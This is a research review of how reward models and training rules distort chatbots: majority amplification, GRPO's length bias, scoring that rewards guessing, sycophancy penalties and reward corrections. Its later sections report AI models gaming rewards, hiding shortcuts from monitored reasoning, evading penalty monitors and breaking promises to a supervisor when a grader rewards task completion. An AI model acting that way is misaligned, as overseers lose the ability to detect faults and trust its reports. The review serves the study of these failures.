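| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

No single value of β gives 60% in every row. In the bottom row, the *majority's* view nearly disappears at low pressure, because the penalty for moving away from the base model preserves the base model's own bias.

Xiao and colleagues trace collapse mainly to such lopsided base models. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so if each token has a 50% chance, ten extra tokens make an answer about 1,000 times less likely. The result is therefore weaker evidence about opinions,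 because a chatbot can express the same view in many ways, and a tiny probability for one long answer doesn't mean that it rarely expresses that view.

Their alternative objective drops the base model and rewards variety instead:

average of [r(y) − ln π(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y and π(y) is the new model's probability of giving it. The average of −ln π(y) is the entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its answers more evenly. If p is the share of answers that are A, the objective is highest when ln(p/(1 − p)) equals A's 0.41-point lead in reward, which gives p = 60% whatever the base model did.

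But the base model also keeps the text readable. Under the new objective, the next-token predictions of OPT-1.3B, a small model, became about as uncertain as a choice among 2,344 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 under the usual objective. Some of Llama-2-7B's output just repeated the word "thank".

Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new rule only to answers to which the base model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. At the best settings, this reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, Llama's answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. They also became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the correction was meant to preserve variety.

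Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the base model but reduce its influence. They point out that the usual penalty does two jobs, since it keeps the text close to the base model's and also encourages variety. Their objective gives each job its own weight, a for variety and b for closeness to the base model, and its solution is

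new probability ∝ (base probability)<sup>b/a</sup> × exp(reward / a)

Ordinary training sets both weights to 1/β. Suppose the base model gives the majority's answer 10% of the time. With a = b = 0.1, the trained chatbot gives that answer 87% of the time, as in the table. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it gives that answer 55% of the time, which is much closer to the raters' 60%.

Slocum and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B. After ordinary preference training, the model's stories about a doctor often reused the same name and the same family relationship. Their method made the stories more varied. Making each word choice more random also added variety but filled the text with non-words.

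However, an intermediate setting worked better than full proportionality (a = 1), and quality began to fall as variety increased. One possible reason is that some disagreement among raters is error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest get it wrong, a chatbot that copies the 60/40 split will be wrong 40% of the time, so amplifying the majority to 88% is an improvement. Proportionality makes more sense for matters of opinion, and Xiao and colleagues ask for it only where no single answer is correct.

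It is less clear how far this has gone in deployed chatbots. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use settings equivalent to a β of 10 to 100. At 10, an 80/20 preference would in theory end up at 99.9999% to 0.0001%, though developers can stop training before that point. Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. A 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also links stronger optimisation to amplified majority views. So researchers have measured very narrow opinions in real models, but they have not separated the effect of the training rule from that of unrepresentative raters or errors in the reward model.

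### Wrong answers that grow longer

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often train on problems whose answers a program can check. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer earns a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The push that each word in an answer receives is roughly

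(R − group average) / (group spread × answer length)

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are right, so the average is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43. Each wrong answer gets a total penalty of 0.58, divided evenly among its words, which is 0.0058 per word for a 100-word answer and 0.00058 for a 1,000-word one. Short right answers also get a bigger boost per word than long ones. The rule therefore favours shorter answers among right ones and longer answers among wrong ones, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

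Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer in training. They suggest that the division by length may explain some of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by length and by spread. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each rule. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on five mathematics tests substantially shorter, without hurting the model's reasoning. Answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also grew less with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

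Implementations of PPO, a training method older than GRPO, can have the same problem. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the code of all five open-source versions they checked. They suspect engineers carried it over from pre-training, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

Later studies mostly support the diagnosis, though they differ on the size of the effect. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones, as the explanation predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones after GRPO training. That alone is weak evidence, because wrong answers can be longer before training too. *R²PO* (2026) measured the change and found that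 over 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at about 212. That increase is only 5%, and it was measured early in training on just 100 problems.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that scores each answer as a whole.

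Giving every word equal weight makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their length, according to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026). If a group has four right answers of 200 words each and four wrong ones of 600, the wrong answers get three times as much total weight. Dr. GRPO also weights words equally. Liu and colleagues derive this weighting from the goal of raising the average reward, so it is unbiased by that standard, even if the balance shifts with length.

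Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards changes how much each question influences training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a question's total influence is proportional to the spread under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. The spread is largest when the model is right half the time, so those questions have the most influence under both rules. Under GRPO, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has 60% as much influence as one it gets right half the time. Under Dr. GRPO, it has 36% as much. Dividing by a small spread does magnify the updates from very easy and very hard questions, but those questions don't dominate training, contrary to what some descriptions suggest.

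The extra weight may even help with hard questions. In the same paper's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%. In a language model, though, learning one question can help or interfere with learning another, and the simulation ruled this out by giving each question its own parameter. Dr. GRPO's updates are also noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer without getting more accurate, a sensible condition given these trade-offs.

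Liu and colleagues ran their direct comparisons on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They did not retrain DeepSeek-R1-Zero with the corrected rule, so it remains unknown how much of the growth in its response length came from the formula.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero.

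Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, although it also gave 36 wrong answers.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

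Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pre-training, where the objective is to match the training text. Even if that text contains no mistakes, it leaves out many facts. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the base model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid this by always saying "I don't know", but it would then match the text badly.

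Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, and preference training does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. But when developers tune their models to do well on tests, the scoring rule discourages admitting doubt. The rule can also serve as the training reward. Liu and colleagues' experiments gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so an honest "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer.

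A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 point therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser drops to 64 − 36 = 28.

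Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question in an AI test to state the confidence threshold for answering. They want this in the main tests because a separate test for false claims has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. Of the ten influential tests they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading guide could still rate an admission of doubt below a helpful answer with factual errors.

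There is little sign of a general change since then. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of four other well-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) rewards a model for declining to answer. New tests cover the problem, but separately. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the questions are about things that do not exist, and every reply that fails to decline counts as a false claim. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on that measure, so the test cannot replace one that also rewards knowledge.

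Changing the reward itself does seem to work. Giving credit for "I don't know" has much the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns none, guessing scores better on average only when the model's chance of being right is above 30%. In experiments on several models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

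Overconfidence in deployed models is well documented. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, according to Kalai and colleagues. A model that is 80% confident on average but right only 10% of the time has a calibration error of about 70%. It is unknown how much of this overconfidence comes from scoring, because the penalty for doubt that Fein and colleagues found in reward models may also contribute.

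## How can a chatbot's reward be corrected?

If a reward model scores agreement one point too high, a developer can subtract that point. The hard part is knowing how much to subtract and from which answers.

### Subtracting points for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they replace the reward r with

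r − λA

A is 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The size of the penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e<sup>βr</sup> among the base model's agreeing answers and its corrections. Suppose each agreeing answer scores one point more than each correction. Then m₁ is e<sup>β</sup> times m₀, so the logarithm equals β and λ equals 1. A one-point penalty therefore cancels the one-point excess at any optimisation pressure. With that penalty, a base model that agrees 40% of the time still does so after training at β = 3; without it, the rate would rise to 93%.

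When scores vary among the agreeing answers or among the corrections, the penalty also depends on the pressure, so a developer who set it from average scores could subtract too much or too little. In an earlier example, every agreeing answer earned 1 point, while 90% of corrections earned 0 and the other 10% earned 3. The average gap is 0.7 points, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.40 at β = 0.5 and none at β = 1, where the well-written corrections are enough to favour correction without a penalty. If instead every correction earns 1 point, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 10% earn 3, corrections have the higher average reward, yet the penalty has to be 1.23 points at β = 3.

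Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while keeping agreement at or below the base model's level. But many models agree too often before any preference training, and the penalty leaves that sycophancy in place, so those models need a larger one. For example, at β = 3, if the excess reward is one point and the penalty is two, agreement falls from 40% to about 3%.

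Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computing, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose the reward is two points higher for agreement on half the prompts and the same either way on the rest, with β = 1 and a base rate of 40%. A penalty of 1.11 points keeps the average at 40%, but agreement rises to 62% on the first half and falls to 18% on the second.

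They have not tested the penalty in training. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is difficult because a chatbot can endorse a claim indirectly, for instance by leaving out the evidence against it. The formula applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer also has to know when that is the case. Much of the agreement that raters reward is correct, and a penalty on all agreement would push the chatbot to contradict users who are right. Developers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, but opinions and personal quarrels have no such answers to check against.

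Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They asked a chatbot for feedback on poems, sometimes adding "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and used GPT-4 to judge which feedback was most positive. A chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would be equally positive after either comment.

They detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while scoring an answer. They trained the probe on examples labelled sycophantic or not, then subtracted its weighted score from the reward. They set the weight so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward across 32 answers to the same request.

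In tests on 300 poems, best-of-N selection with the original reward made the feedback more sycophantic as N grew to 32, while selection with the penalty made it less sycophantic. This is encouraging, but selecting among finished answers is a much weaker test than training, which can change the answers until the probe no longer detects their sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle.

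They also didn't measure how much the penalty reduced answer quality. If the reward and the sycophancy score follow bell curves and are unrelated, picking the best of 32 answers by the corrected reward would deliver roughly 80% of the usual gain in the original reward. The loss would be somewhat larger if sycophantic answers tend to earn more, although some of the lost reward would have been for flattery.

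The main alternative is to train on examples of the desired behaviour. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. According to Papadatos and Freedman, this reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions about language research, the topic of the examples, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

### Separating quality from length and style

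A developer who penalises an unwanted trait has to choose how much to subtract from the reward. The developer can instead try to train a reward model that never learns to favour the trait.

In Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the keyword "AI", GPT-4.1 usually preferred the answer without the keyword when the content was similar. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of such pairs, because the rankings provided little signal for separating the keyword from quality.

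Matched pairs supply that reason. Someone rewrites an answer to change only the trait, raters compare the two versions, and their choices are added to the training data. Of Hahm and colleagues' 5,120 pairs, about 2,110 had the keyword only in the chosen answer and about six had it only in the rejected one. In the test, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of matched pairs. At that rate, adding about 3,600 matched pairs would make the two totals equal. A reward model that relied on the keyword alone would then give it no weight, and one that also measured quality would probably need fewer pairs.

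Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers to expose biases towards lists, jargon and vagueness, and also fine-tuned reward models on pairs of original and rewritten answers. The models' preferences moved closer to people's, and the models did not become less accurate on a standard benchmark. The main weakness of this method is that someone has to think of each trait in advance. Rewriting can also change more than intended, since a longer version of an answer usually contains something new.

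Causal methods are meant to remove the influence of irrelevant traits on the reward without listing those traits. One, RRM, adds comparisons to the training data that use answers taken from other questions. An answer to the user's question should beat an answer to a different question, however long or polished, and two answers to other questions should tie. Length and formatting can't predict these results, so the reward model is less likely to rely on them.

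But clear writing doesn't depend on the question either, so a method of this kind may remove some of the reward for it. That could be one reason RRM, like another specialised reward model in Hahm and colleagues' tests, slowed the keyword's spread but also lowered quality.

When the trait is easy to measure, a simpler method is to estimate its effect and remove it, as Arena's style control does for its rankings. For length, a developer can train a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that predicts raters' choices without relying on it, and then use only the second. Overcorrecting causes errors where length is useful, as in the newer reward models that score correct answers lower for being wordy. A developer should test a correction both on questions that call for long answers and on questions that don't.

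### Changing who judges, and when

These corrections take raters' judgments as given and try to interpret them better. A developer can also collect different judgments.

Averaging hides disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose 60% of raters choose lists over prose 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose prose 80% of the time. Together they choose lists in 56% of comparisons. At β = 10, a chatbot that began with an even split would use lists 92% of the time, which suits the majority but not the 40% of raters who usually choose prose.

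With a separate reward model for each group, the developer can see the conflict and decide how to handle it. If users say which style they want, the chatbot can use the matching reward. If it has to treat everyone alike, training can maximise the average reward of whichever group is worse off, as Sagawa and colleagues did for classifiers. In this example, that gives an even split between lists and prose, regardless of the groups' sizes.

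Ignoring group size protects small groups, but it also gives 1% of raters as much influence as the other 99%. This can be harmful on factual questions, because protecting the reward of a group that shares a misconception means sometimes repeating the misconception. Choosing a reward to match the user is also risky, because a chatbot that knows a user's group can tell the user what that group likes to hear. Separate scores are best suited to matters of taste and questions of opinion with no correct answer.

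Another option is to replace raters with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against a list of principles, and its choices train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports such methods. If sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, better statistics won't remove it, but a rule against endorsing false claims might.

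A model that applies principles still has to interpret them. Hahm and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The rank correlation was 0.48, which means the two models put a given pair of answers in the same order about 74% of the time, so the choice of judge would change many of the labels. Better principles would not have kept out the keyword either. They can correct a judge's reasons for choosing an answer, but a reward model trained on the choices is not given those reasons.

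Ratings can also come too early. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, users approved when the chatbot falsely claimed to have booked a ticket, because they had not yet tried to travel. Suppose 90% of users approve of the false claim at first and 5% after the day of the trip, while approval of an honest error message rises from 40% to 60%. The lie then scores 50 percentage points higher than the honest message if the reward is based on immediate ratings, but 55 points lower if it is based on later ones.

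Later ratings are harder to collect and less informative. Many users won't reply, and those whom the chatbot served worst may have stopped using it. Many other things affect how a decision turns out, so the effect of one answer is harder to detect. Detecting an effect one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many ratings. A company could have a language model simulate the consequences and ask for a rating afterwards, but the rating would be only as good as the simulation.

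Users never see some consequences. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded not to apologise may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Delayed ratings therefore work better for bookings, code and purchases than for personal advice.

### When a penalty hides the fault

A penalty lowers the reward only for faults that a detector finds, so training favours the faults it misses. Suppose a base model agrees with users' false beliefs 40% of the time, and the reward gives agreement one extra point. The developer subtracts that point when a detector flags agreement, but the detector flags only 80% of agreeing answers. After training at β = 3, the chatbot agrees 76% of the time, nearly twice as often as before. The developer nevertheless sees a large improvement, because the share of all answers that are flagged has fallen from 32% to 13%.

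Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a similar argument about AI agents that earn rewards for completing a task and penalties when a monitor catches them breaking a rule. If breaking the rule gains g points, the penalty is k points and the chance of detection is d, breaking it pays whenever

g > d × k

If breaking the rule gains the agent 1 point and the penalty for being caught is 4, the penalty deters violations only while the monitor catches more than a quarter of them. Further training can make an agent better at avoiding detection, so the penalty may stop working. A better monitor helps, but Baum expects the agent to adapt to that too.

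*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

During training, words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these signs track the number of shortcuts accurately, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so much of the drop in wording must have come from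 the model saying less about each one.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since training on the task may have encouraged that anyway. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because developers rely on that text to find faults.

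A model could also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Ordinary tests can't distinguish such a model from an honest one, because both act the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor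 not to use an editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader in all three conflicts, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear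 in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

All these versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't apply to the released model. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji reported a course project that repeated the experiment on the open model OLMo 3 and did not find the effect, possibly because OLMo 3 had much less reinforcement learning, though the project doesn't establish this.

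Correcting the reward may teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader dislikes flattery. The model could then flatter users wherever it expects a different grader or none. Højmark and colleagues mention one partial remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a way of defying its developers. This can also generalise badly. A developer could also run Højmark and colleagues' test before and after correcting a reward to see whether the improvement depends on what the model thinks the grader wants.

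### Choosing a correction

The methods need different information, and the evidence for them comes from different settings.

| Correction | What it needs | What it was tested on | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreement | A detector of agreement, and knowledge of when the user is wrong | Feedback on 300 poems with best-of-N, for a similar penalty | Can hide the fault; effect on quality unmeasured |
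| Matched pairs | Answers that differ in one trait, with new ratings | Reward models | Misses traits that nobody listed |
| Causal training (RRM) | Answers taken from other questions | The keyword experiment | Most of the gain in quality |
| Removing the effect of length | A measure of length | Reward models and Arena's rankings | More errors where longer answers are better |
| Separate scores for groups | Raters' group membership | Classifiers, for the worst-group objective | Lower average accuracy |
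| Written principles | Rules and a model to apply them | GPT-4.1's rankings in the keyword experiment | Inherits the judge's biases; the keyword still spread |
| Delayed ratings | Users who report back | Simulated bookings show the problem, not the remedy | Fewer and noisier ratings |

Matched pairs of responses that differ only in length or formatting look like the best place to start correcting those biases, because raters' choices between them reveal what people want when all else is equal. A penalty for agreeing with false claims is worth trying on questions with known answers. Neither correction changes the training rule, which can exaggerate the preferences in even a perfect reward. To prevent that, developers would also need an objective like Xiao and colleagues', which aims to match the full spread of raters' preferences, including those of minorities.

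Whichever correction a developer uses, they should keep at least one measure of the fault out of the reward. In the example with the 80% detector, people who read a random sample of 100 answers would find about 76 that endorsed a false belief, while the detector flagged 13. Such a check stays useful only if its results don't become another penalty. The developer can still use them to decide whether to release the model, as OpenAI can now do with testers' doubts.
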